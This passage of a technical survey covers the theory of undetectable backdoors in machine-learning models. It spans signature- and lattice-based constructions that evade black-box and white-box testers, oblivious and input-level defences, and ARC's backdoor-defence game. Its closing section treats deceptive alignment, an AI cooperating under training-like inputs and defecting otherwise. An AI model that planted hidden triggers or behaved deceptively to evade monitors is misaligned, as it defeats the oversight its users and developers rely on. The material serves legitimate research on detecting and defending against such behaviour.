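An honest training algorithm, Train, takes samples from the clean distribution D and returns a classifier h with labels +1 and −1. The attacker's algorithm, Backdoor, returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a triggered input A(x) that lies within a fixed distance γ of x and gets the opposite label:

h̃(A(x)) = −h̃(x).

The attacker can therefore flip the label in either direction instead of always producing one target label. The limit γ also rules out the trivial trigger that replaces a stop sign with a speed-limit sign, if the two pictures are further apart than γ.

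The definition of closeness can be put as a game:

1. A referee tosses a fair coin and runs Train for heads or Backdoor for tails.
2. The tester receives the resulting classifier, but not the key.
3. The tester guesses which algorithm produced it.

The tester's advantage is

| Pr[tester answers "Trojan", given h] − Pr[tester answers "Trojan", given h̃] |.

The advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a tester who is never wrong. A tester with an advantage of 0.1 can guess right 55 per cent of the time. The probabilities average over the training sample and the random numbers used in training, so the clean reference is the distribution of models that honest training might produce. The tester may know exactly how Train and Backdoor work.

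In cryptography, "efficient" and "noticeably" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, which one can think of as the size of the problem. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. A function of n is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰⁰ isn't. The Trojan is undetectable if, for every data distribution D, every polynomial-time tester has a negligible advantage.

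A negligible advantage stays negligible when a tester examines more models. With k models from the same source, the advantage is at most about k times the best advantage on one model. If the best advantage on one model is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the advantage with a billion models is at most about 2⁻⁷⁰.

But this definition, like the risk criterion of Wang and colleagues, doesn't constrain the models at any particular n. A Trojan could satisfy it and still be easy to detect at every value of n in use today.

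### What unlimited computing time would add

Let P be the distribution of honest models and Q the attacker's. A tester who makes no random choices simply has a set E of models to call Trojaned, and the advantage is |P(E) − Q(E)|. With unlimited computing time, the tester can use any set E, so the best possible advantage is

max |P(E) − Q(E)| = TV(P, Q),

the total variation distance. Random choices can't improve on this, because a tester who makes them only averages over testers who don't.

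An efficient tester can use only sets that a fast program can recognise. Its advantage can therefore be smaller than the total variation distance but never larger, so computational closeness is a weaker requirement than statistical closeness.

The gap between the two can be very large. Take a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches 100 random bits into 200 bits that look random. It can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and truly random strings is at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A tester with unlimited time could try every 100-bit input and would almost never be wrong. If the generator is secure, an efficient tester can do barely better than guessing.

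The toy example with two weights has no such gap. The attacker who repeats honest training until the second weight falls below −0.05 has a total variation distance of 0.52 from the honest trainer. A tester can ask for the label of (+1, 20) and answer "Trojan" if it is −1. This flags all of the attacker's models and 48 per cent of the honest ones, so a single query achieves an advantage of 0.52, the largest possible.

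### When the tester can only ask questions

Goldwasser and colleagues call a Trojan black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can tell the poisoned model from a clean one by only submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. The tester can choose any inputs and base each one on earlier outputs.

This is much more demanding than a test on ordinary inputs. If honest training always gives the toy weights (1, 0), clean inputs can't reveal the poisoned model (1, −0.1), but a tester who may choose any input can catch it with (+1, 20). A tester who reads the weights can also catch it, since the second weight should be 0.

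They also define a weaker version, statistic-access undetectability, in which the tester gets only averages over the clean distribution. The two models' averages may differ by up to some ε. If the only average is the share of correct labels, this amounts to comparing clean accuracies, as Guo and colleagues do.

Their black-box theorem relies on digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the owner of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if no efficient attacker without the secret key can produce a new valid signature, even after seeing signatures on messages of their choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on at least this assumption.

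The theorem is that if strongly unforgeable signatures exist, then for every efficient training procedure there is a black-box undetectable Trojan. It applies to any type of model whose inputs are long enough to contain a signature.

The proof shows more than the definition requires. Even a tester who can query the original model and read the poisoned model's code cannot find any input on which the two differ, because finding one would require forging a signature. The result therefore holds even for the most specific clean reference, which is the same model before tampering. The two models also disagree on only a negligible fraction of ordinary inputs, since otherwise random sampling would find a difference.

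A tester who can read the model's code may still see that something is wrong, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone with this access. The tester might know that the model contains a Trojan but be unable to trigger it.

They also prove non-replicability, which means that an onlooker who sees many triggered inputs is no better at making new ones than someone who has only the model. They make this comparison because a clean model may have its own adversarial examples, which an onlooker could find without seeing any triggered inputs. If honest training produced a model with no adversarial examples, every input to the poisoned model would have an adversarial example, but only someone with the key could find it.

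Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every neural network can be turned into one of similar size that computes the same function and doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the loss. So a user can't remove a Trojan from a network converted this way by training it a little more with gradient descent. But the lack of change gives a tester with access to the weights a new clue, because an ordinary network usually changes when trained on a new loss.

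### When the tester can read the weights

A white-box tester receives the complete model, including its architecture and weights. The tester can run the model on any input, so a Trojan that is white-box undetectable is also black-box undetectable.

White-box undetectability means that none of the efficient measurements discussed so far can have noticeably different distributions for poisoned and clean models. Suppose a score based on sorted weights exceeded some threshold for 60 per cent of poisoned models and 10 per cent of clean ones. A tester who used the score would have an advantage of 0.5, so the Trojan would not be undetectable. If the tester has clean data, the requirement also applies to clean accuracy and to the disagreement rate with a freshly trained clean model.

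Goldwasser and colleagues prove this guarantee for two kinds of network with one hidden layer. In both, honest training draws the hidden weights at random and trains only the output weights. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. The clean reference is therefore a model trained with the same algorithm and data but with untampered random numbers.

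Their main white-box theorem concerns random Fourier features, where the hidden units compute cosines. It assumes that at least one of two lattice problems is hard even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. One problem is to estimate the length of its shortest non-zero vector, and the other is to find a full set of short independent vectors. An efficient tester would give an efficient quantum algorithm for both problems on every lattice, so the theorem holds even if one of the problems is hard only on some lattices.

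The other result covers networks with ReLU units, which return max(0, z) for an input z. It assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a cloud of normally distributed points is slightly stretched in a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

| Models covered | What the tester sees | Assumption | Can an onlooker reuse the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model with long enough inputs | Outputs only | One-way functions exist | No |
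| Random Fourier features | Weights, training data and training randomness | Lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | Yes |
| Random ReLU networks | Weights, training data and training randomness | Sparse PCA is hard | Yes |

Showing the training randomness to the tester doesn't help detect the backdoor, because the attacker's random numbers are indistinguishable from honest ones. A customer who makes the trainer prove that they ran the right algorithm on the right data is still exposed to the attack. The customer must also supply the random numbers or have proof that they are genuine. Even this works only if the customer is buying only computing power, because a customer who also relies on the trainer's expertise may have no agreed algorithm to check.

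The theorem on Fourier features also assumes that the output layer never gives an input a score too close to zero. This assumption ensures that the trigger works on every input, but it isn't needed to hide the trigger.

In an input with d coordinates, the trigger changes at most d^(1/c) coordinates and has length at most 2d^(1/(2c)), where the attacker can pick any whole number c. With 10,000 coordinates and c = 2, the trigger changes at most 100 coordinates and has length at most 20. With c = 4, it changes at most 10 and has length at most about 6.3.

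But the proof relies on the hardness of a lattice problem in only d^(1/c) dimensions. A 10-dimensional lattice problem is easy, so with c = 4 the theorem gives the attacker no real security at this size. A tester would still have to find the right 10 coordinates, which might be difficult, but the proof does not rely on that difficulty. An attacker who wants security in practice therefore needs a larger trigger or much larger inputs, even though the theorem allows very small triggers.

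Goldwasser and colleagues prove that undetectable Trojans exist. This is narrower than their statement that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, and it is compatible with the success of TrojAI's detectors against ordinary Trojans. Their white-box results don't cover modern deep networks, whose hidden layers change during training. They call this work a proof of concept and leave open whether such a Trojan would survive further gradient descent.

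### What the tester knows about the attack

In the distinguishing game, the tester may know the attacker's whole method except for the key, and fails because it lacks computing time. A real inspector usually doesn't know the method. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* treats detection as a choice between two statistical hypotheses, that the model is clean or that it contains a Trojan. Its impossibility result rests on the tester not knowing the attacker, rather than on a cryptographic assumption.

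Many different attacks can put a Trojan in a model, and a test that works well against one may fail against another. The paper concludes that every useful detector must assume something about the attacker, whether openly or not, much as Khaddaj and colleagues concluded for triggers in training data. It also proves that detection is possible under suitable conditions.

An inspector might instead have examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier incident. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that such examples can be very useful if the attacker used only data poisoning. Kaneko assumes that the rule for what counts as a trigger affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

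His argument starts from a model that, after training on m labelled examples, responds to triggers and ignores other inputs, with an error rate of at most ε on each group. A defender who has m labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and get a program that recognises triggers with an error rate of at most ε. So an attacker can plant a rule in this way only if a defender can learn it from the same amount of data.

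Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the text, the attack's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

This doesn't contradict the undetectability theorems, whose attackers use the training randomness or change the model directly. The tasks also differ, because Kaneko's defender starts with labelled triggers and tries to reconstruct the rule, while a tester in the distinguishing game has no triggers and only has to decide whether a Trojan exists.

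### A clean reference built by hand

For random features, honest training gives the hidden weights a known distribution, so one can prove that the attacker's weights look the same. A pre-trained deep network has no such known distribution, so *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) chooses its own clean reference.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a classifier functionally clean if it does its intended task and has no trigger planted by an attacker. Any classifier that agrees with a functionally clean one on every input is also functionally clean. A clean-reference distribution may be any distribution over functionally clean classifiers, whether or not an honest trainer would produce them.

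Choudhary and colleagues compare their poisoned networks with reference networks, made by adding random noise to some of the weights of a clean pre-trained network. They prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient white-box tester can distinguish the two with an advantage that stays above a fixed level as the layers get wider. The theorem covers image classifiers that end in a fixed number of fully connected layers.

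A sound detector must accept every clean model, including the noisy ones. If it can't distinguish a poisoned network from a noisy clean one, it must either accept the poisoned network or flag noisy clean networks about as often as poisoned ones.

An inspector of real models has a different problem, because honest publishers don't normally add noise to their weights. Write f for the original network, f′ for the noisy clean one and f̃ for the poisoned one, and let a(·) be the probability that a test raises an alarm. Then

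|a(f̃) − a(f)| ≤ |a(f̃) − a(f′)| + |a(f′) − a(f)|.

The theorem limits the first term on the right but not the second. A test that recognises added noise would flag both f̃ and f′, and it would be useful if nearly all the honest models the inspector sees have no added noise. An inspector who has the original network can easily tell it from f̃ by comparing their weights.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that an advantage against f′ carries over to f because the two networks agree on almost all inputs. This is true for a test that uses only labels on ordinary inputs, but a white-box tester also sees the weights. The hand-built reference therefore shows that no efficient test can accept all functionally clean models and still reject these poisoned ones. It doesn't show that the poisoned networks resemble the models people publish.

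It is also unclear whether the noisy networks are functionally clean. Choudhary and colleagues write that f′ returns the same label as f on every input, but their lemma covers only inputs on which the original network's top score leads by a sufficient margin. They assume such a margin for nearly all ordinary inputs but not for triggered ones. In their experiments, the two networks agreed on 97.17 to 99.97 per cent of inputs. The trigger made for the poisoned network worked about as often on f′ as on f, which is good evidence that the noise did not create that Trojan.

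Clean accuracy is a bigger problem at the sizes they tested. The noisy networks were within 0.2 percentage points of the originals, but some poisoned ones were much less accurate. For a ResNet trained on photographs of house numbers, the noisy networks averaged 94.3 per cent accuracy and the poisoned ones 85.2 per cent. A tester who tries one labelled picture and answers "Trojan" if the network gets it wrong has an advantage of 0.091, and using more pictures would increase it.

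This is consistent with the theorem, which only requires the advantage to approach zero as the layers get wider. The theorem would allow an advantage of 1/ln n, which is still about 0.07 at n = 1,000,000. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is weaker than a negligible one and explain that known algorithms for sparse PCA rule out a negligible bound.

### Removing a Trojan without finding it

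A user who can't detect a Trojan may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that apply the same treatment to every model, clean or poisoned.

Goldwasser and colleagues treat the Trojan as a malicious choice among all models with low enough risk. The defence replaces this choice with one from a canonical distribution over accurate clean models, such as the distribution that honest training produces. The defender defines this distribution without looking at the suspect model. The defence is secure if, for every suspect model with risk at most ε₀, it returns a model g with risk at most ε₁ whose distribution is close to the canonical one.

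The defender also chooses how to measure closeness. The strictest option requires the total variation distance between the distribution of g and the canonical distribution to be negligible, so even a tester with unlimited time could not tell them apart. A weaker option, for numerical outputs, requires the prediction on each input to be within some δ of the canonical prediction.

The defence requires the suspect model to be accurate, but the user can check this with roughly 1/ε₀² labelled samples and so doesn't have to trust the model. Its security rests on the assumption that the true labels follow a sufficiently simple pattern and that the attacker doesn't control them. The defence must also require fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the user could discard the suspect one and train a replacement.

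One theorem gives conditions under which a whole model can be cleaned. The inputs must be strings of +1s and −1s, all equally likely. Any function of these strings is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the coordinates. The true labels must be close to a function h whose non-zero weights all have size at least τ. Shallow decision trees are an example of such functions, for a suitable τ.

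If the suspect model is within τ/2 of h in root-mean-square distance, each of its parity weights is within τ/2 of the corresponding weight in h. Every parity with weight at least τ in h therefore has weight at least τ/2 in the suspect model. A known algorithm can find all such parities efficiently. The defender then estimates their weights from fresh data, and the resulting model meets the strict total-variation requirement.

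Other theorems correct the model's prediction on only one input at a time, which can take much less work. One applies when the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region in n dimensions and the true labels are close to a linear function. To get a prediction at x*, the defender picks two random points on a line with x*, queries the suspect model at both, and uses the line through those two predictions to calculate a value at x*. Each point on its own is evenly distributed over the region, so it rarely lands where the model is wrong. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the method needs no labelled data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n samples.

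This works for every x* in the region, including one the attacker picks. Averaging the model's answers near x*, a common defence against adversarial examples, lacks this guarantee because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of x*.

For the method's output to be within δ of the canonical prediction, the suspect model must be within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs, which is 0.00005 for n = 100 and δ = 0.1. The attacker can still push the output up or down within the margin δ. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, an improved method removes this bias on average and reduces the growth in error from a factor of about n to about n^0.9, or from 100 to 63 in this example, leaving constants aside. A similar method for polynomials of degree k multiplies the error by a factor on the order of (nk²)^k.

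The conditions on the inputs are also restrictive, since photographs and text are nothing like evenly distributed points in a convex region. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their 2024 results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models. The guarantee for a single answer also applies only inside the region of ordinary inputs. The toy trigger moves x₂ from 0 to 20, far outside that region, so a defender would have to reject that input or recognise the trigger at run time, a problem that Christiano and colleagues study.

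## Christiano and colleagues: agreement on all but a small share of inputs

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) defines a poisoned model as close to the original if the two disagree on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether that input activates a Trojan. This may be possible even when the defender can't tell whether the model contains a Trojan.

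Christiano and colleagues give the defender an input as well as the model because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that a Trojan can be undetectable from the model alone. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes Trojans that no test of the model can detect, however much computing time it uses. Checking inputs as they arrive is enough if the attacker has only one chance to change the model, because the defender can add a monitor afterwards.

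### The game

The models are functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1, and both players know the class F that the functions come from. The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses the clean distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a second function f* from F.
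4. The referee tosses a fair coin. For heads, the defender receives f and a new random input x from D. For tails, the defender receives f* and x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The attacker's replacement f* is ε-valid if

Pr[ f*(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

The defender wins by accepting after heads and rejecting after tails. If f* is not ε-valid, the defender wins after tails whatever the answer.

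The defender can read the full description of the function and draw random inputs from D, labeled by that function. The definition doesn't use the correct labels, so f may be a poor classifier. The clean reference is the model before tampering, and f* can differ from it in accuracy by at most ε. This condition applies to a particular pair of models, whereas the risk criterion of Wang and colleagues applies only in the limit of large samples.

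The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method satisfies

E[ min Pr(defender wins) ] ≥ 1 − δ, for every D and every f in F,

where the expectation is over the trigger x* and the minimum is over the attacker's choice of f*. A single method must therefore work against every attacker, including those who know it. Blind guessing gives a confidence of ½.

A monitor with high confidence can still raise many false alarms. The probability of losing is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, so a confidence of 99 per cent allows false alarms on up to 2 per cent of ordinary inputs. If one in 10 million prompts contains the trigger, as in the earlier example, the monitor could raise about 200,000 false alarms for every real trigger. A practical monitor would need a far smaller δ.

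### Why the trigger must be random

Christiano and colleagues use a simple class of functions to show that defence would fail if the attacker could see x* before choosing f. For each input z, the class contains one function that returns 1 on z and 0 everywhere else. All inputs are equally likely.

The attacker chooses f to return 1 only on x*, and f* to return 1 only on some other random input. With n = 20, these two functions disagree on only two of about a million inputs. At x*, the attack replaces f's unusual output of 1 with the usual 0. Whether or not the function is poisoned, the defender receives a function that returns 1 on a single random input, together with an unrelated random input. (The two inputs could coincide by chance, but the attacker can adjust for this.) The defender can therefore only guess whether the function is poisoned.

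In the actual game, the attacker must choose f before the random trigger x* is drawn. The trigger almost certainly misses the input where f returns 1, so f* has to return 1 on x*. Only one function in the class does. The defender can reject whenever the function returns 1 on the given input, which raises a false alarm on about one in a million ordinary inputs.

An attacker who could choose the trigger freely could also defeat the defender. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the four researchers did this work, explains that such an attacker could take any two functions that agree on most inputs and pick an input on which they differ. The definition would then give no way to tell the original function from the replacement.

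The guarantee averages over triggers, but real attackers choose theirs, so it is weaker against them than it may appear. A method with 99 per cent confidence could miss every trigger in some fixed set whose probability under D is at most 2 per cent. A phrase that occurs in one in 10 million prompts could easily belong to such a set.

The game does not cover the toy example with two weights. The model with weights (1, −0.1) has a working Trojan and a disagreement rate of 0. Its triggered input, (+1, 20), has probability 0, so the referee never draws it. The referee can draw only (+1, 0) or (−1, 0), and changing the label of either would make the disagreement rate at least 0.5. For any ε below 0.5, the attacker therefore has no valid f*, and a defender who always accepts wins every time on this distribution.

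In their work on oblivious defence, Goldwasser and colleagues make the opposite choice by letting the attacker pick the input while nature picks the data and the true labels. They also aim only for a canonical label, whereas Christiano and colleagues' defender must work out what the original function would have returned on that exact input.

### The threshold with unlimited computing time

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that F can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence lies between

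max(½, 1 − 15dε) and max(½, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2).

So as d grows, the confidence approaches 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

A smaller ε helps the defender, although it makes the poisoned model harder to notice in ordinary tests. If f* may differ from f on very few inputs, and one of them must be a random trigger, then f* has to be an unusual function for its class. A class with a large VC dimension contains more such functions and so gives the attacker more options, much as spare capacity does in Manoj and Blum's theory.

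The proof of the upper limit uses an attacker who picks d inputs that F can label in every possible way. One input gets most of the probability and always has the label 0, while the other d − 1 inputs each have probability ε and a random label. The trigger is one of these rare inputs with probability (d − 1)ε, and in that case the attacker changes only that input's label. The new labels are as random as the old ones, so the defender can only guess and loses half of those games.

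For the lower limit, the defender tries to predict f(x′), where x′ is the given input, and rejects if the prediction differs from the label that the given function returns. The method has three steps:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labelled by the given function.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict the label of x′ from this sample alone.
3. Repeat with new samples and take a majority vote.

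Even if the given function is f*, each sample has at most a 20 per cent chance of containing an input on which f and f* disagree. If a sample contains no such input, its labels are exactly those of f. An algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth can then predict the label of a new random input from m − 1 examples with an error rate of at most d/m. The trigger counts as a new random input because the referee drew it after the attacker chose f. Voting makes it very unlikely that samples containing a disagreement decide the result.

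For a class of VC dimension 100, the two limits are 1 − 1,500ε and 1 − 49.5ε, but never less than ½:

| Disagreement rate ε | Confidence the defender can guarantee | Upper limit on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 150,000 | 99% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 50.5% |

A confidence of 99 per cent is therefore possible if ε is at most about 1 in 150,000 and impossible if ε is above about 1 in 5,000. The theorem does not settle whether it is possible for values in between.

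If f and f* disagree on 1 in 150,000 inputs, each sample has about 30,000 inputs, and the learning algorithm's error rate is at most 0.33 per cent. The proof requires about 1,400 votes to bring the risk from contaminated samples below 0.1 per cent, or about 42 million inputs in total. f and f* could disagree on about 280 of them. A learner trained on all 42 million inputs at once might learn the Trojan too, so the defender has to keep the samples small and separate.

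For large neural networks, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. If d is a billion, 99 per cent confidence requires an ε below about 7 × 10⁻¹³, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a trigger that occurs in one in 10 million prompts. But these limits apply to the worst distribution and the worst original function in the class. ARC also points out that networks often learn from far less data than VC theory suggests, which would also help a defence based on learning.

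### Resampling nearby functions

The longer version of the paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), has a second method that doesn't retrain on samples. The defender draws a random function h from the neighbourhood of the given function f′ and rejects if h(x′) ≠ f′(x′). The probability of drawing h is proportional to

P(h)·exp(−m·|h − f′|),

where |h − f′| is the disagreement rate between h and f′, P is a distribution over functions that the defender chose in advance, and m determines how strongly the draw favours functions close to f′.

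The proof again relies on the random trigger. If the defender draws h from the neighbourhood of f, h has a small probability of disagreeing with f on a random trigger. Replacing f with f* multiplies the probability of drawing any particular h by at most exp(2mε), whatever the trigger. With m = 1/ε, this factor is about 7.4, so the error stays small if it was small enough initially. For a suitable P, the probability of losing is at most of order dε·ln(1/(dε)), slightly worse than the bound for voting.

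Christiano and colleagues nevertheless consider this approach more promising for real Trojans. The defender needs only one draw and might approximate it by adding random noise to the network's weights, without training anything from scratch. They also hope the approach could detect odd behaviour already present in the original function.

### When the defender has limited computing time

The algorithm by Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ, a method that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ achieves confidence 1 − δ whenever ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ). The definition needs this limit on ε because even a defender with unlimited computation loses too often when ε is large.

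They compare this with efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find, with high probability, a close approximation to any function in the class, whatever distribution the examples come from. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the fast learning algorithm in the voting method.

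The converse fails. A counterexample is a class of 2ⁿ functions whose labels are all independent and random. No efficient algorithm can learn this class, because the labels it is trained on contain no information about the others. But any two of the functions almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid replacement and the defender can always accept.

That defence is trivial, but a small change to the class gives the attacker a valid move. Suppose each function may have one exceptional input, and its description states that input and its label. The attacker can then make the trigger the exceptional input, but the defender only has to read the description and check whether x′ is the exception.

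Both examples are artificial. Writing down a random function would take an exponentially large table, so the proof assumes that all programs can query a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions, which are efficient to compute, would also work if one-way functions exist.

### Circuits that hide the change

Efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, under the cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and ARC describes such circuits as essentially as expressive as neural networks. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that no efficient test can tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits with the same size and behaviour.

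The attacker also uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. Its secret key K determines a label C(x) for every input x, and the labels look random to anyone without the key. The key's owner can "puncture" it at an input x*. The punctured key still gives the right label for every other input, but C(x*) looks random even to someone who has the punctured key.

The proof compares three obfuscated circuits:

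| Circuit | Labels away from x* | Label at x* |
|---|---|---|
| Original, f | computed with K | computed with K |
| Intermediate | computed with the punctured key | stored, equal to C(x*) |
| Replacement, f* | computed with the punctured key | stored, opposite of C(x*) |

The first two circuits return the same label on every input, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. The last two differ only in the stored label, and a defender who could tell them apart would learn something about C(x*) from the punctured key. An efficient defender therefore does at most negligibly better than guessing, even though f* differs from f on a single input and ε is only 2⁻ⁿ.

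With unlimited time, the defender would almost always win this game. If n is 100 and a million bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class, then d is at most a million, and the voting method fails with probability below 10⁻²². The attacker depends entirely on the defender's limited computing time, as with Goldwasser and colleagues' Trojans that survive inspection of the weights.

The construction also differs greatly from ordinary attacks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes earlier Trojans built with indistinguishability obfuscation as far from practical. Kaneko writes that the impossibility result assumes that the attacker chooses the function directly, so it does not apply to an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned data.

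However, Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. In one experiment, Kaneko tried to generate them from the poisoned language model. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. An existing tool, Piccolo, proposed likely triggers, and the defender labelled each prompt by whether it made the model misbehave.

For triggers with one or two strings, this worked as well as using the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs did not recover the rule to 95 per cent accuracy, even with 10,000 examples. A defender who recovers the rule can use it to screen incoming prompts.

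### Decision trees, where defence is faster than learning

A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, moves left or right depending on its value, and returns the label at the leaf it reaches. Christiano and colleagues give a very fast defence for trees with at most s leaves when all n-bit inputs are equally likely. The defender follows the given input's path through the tree, counts the distinct bits read along the way, and rejects if there are too many.

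If a path depends on k bits, a share 2^−k of all inputs reaches its leaf. Suppose the trigger's path depends on k bits in f and k* bits in f*. At least a share 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs reaches both of the trigger's leaves, and f and f* disagree on all of them. This share can't exceed ε, so at least one of the two paths must be long.

The long path is probably in f*. The original tree has at most s leaves, so the probability that a random input reaches a leaf covering a share δ/s or less of all inputs is at most δ. The defender therefore rejects the input when 2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s for the given function. This rule achieves confidence 1 − δ for any ε below δ²/s². For a tree with 100 leaves and 99 per cent confidence, the defender rejects any input whose path depends on at least 14 bits, and ε must be below 1 in 100 million.

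The check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no random examples, whereas any learning algorithm needs some. This does not prove that decision trees are hard to learn. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns them from random examples alone, but efficient algorithms exist that can also query the label of any input, as the defender can.

Christiano and colleagues have not found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. One candidate is the class of polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows logarithmically with n. In *Research Areas in Information Theory and Cryptography*, the UK government's AI Security Institute lists finding such a class as a central theoretical challenge.

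Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if, like the path check, it examines how the model computes its answer. Thomas Read found a logical formula that defeats an obvious defence of this kind, which flags an input if it gives some gate an unusual combination of values. Read's formula differs from the original only on the input 1, 1, …, 1, 0, yet on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination with probability at least 1/8, so the trigger gives no gate a rare combination. Simplifying the formula first would expose a part that is true with probability only 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

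Researchers have also begun to look for such defences in neural networks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) develops methods for detecting unusual internal mechanisms and tests them on Trojans.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study Trojans as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when its input contains signs of training and uncooperatively when those signs are missing. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, D is the training distribution, and x* is a rare input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Nobody plants this behaviour deliberately, so the game treats the training process as an adversary. In the conference talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) calls this a worst-case assumption about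 training.

ARC argues that ε would probably be small in this case. If the two models disagreed much more often than 1/d, and the amount of training data grew in proportion to the number of weights, they would disagree often during training, and training would remove the deceptive behaviour. With ε this small, detection should be possible in principle, by the theorem on unlimited computing time.

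Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the random trigger is the weak point of the analogy. A deceptive model would stop cooperating because of its own reasoning about whether it was in training, and the inputs on which it did so need not be random. The voting method may succeed in the game only because small samples are likely to miss a random trigger. It also trains new models, even though training produced the deceptive one. Christiano and colleagues consider resampling somewhat more promising, though it has similar problems, and they expect mechanistic defences to transfer better.

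Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. But trained networks are already hard to understand, so a looser kind of obfuscation could still hide the mechanism. However, a developer may know more than the defender in the game. Anyone with the original key K could calculate C(x′) and compare it with the circuit's output. For a trained model, Hilton suggests examining the training data and the model during training to see when the hidden behaviour appears.

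ARC proposes several variants of the game that replace the random trigger with other restrictions. The attacker could choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or the attacker's own computation could be limited. Another variant would show the defender every step of the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for observing the whole training process.
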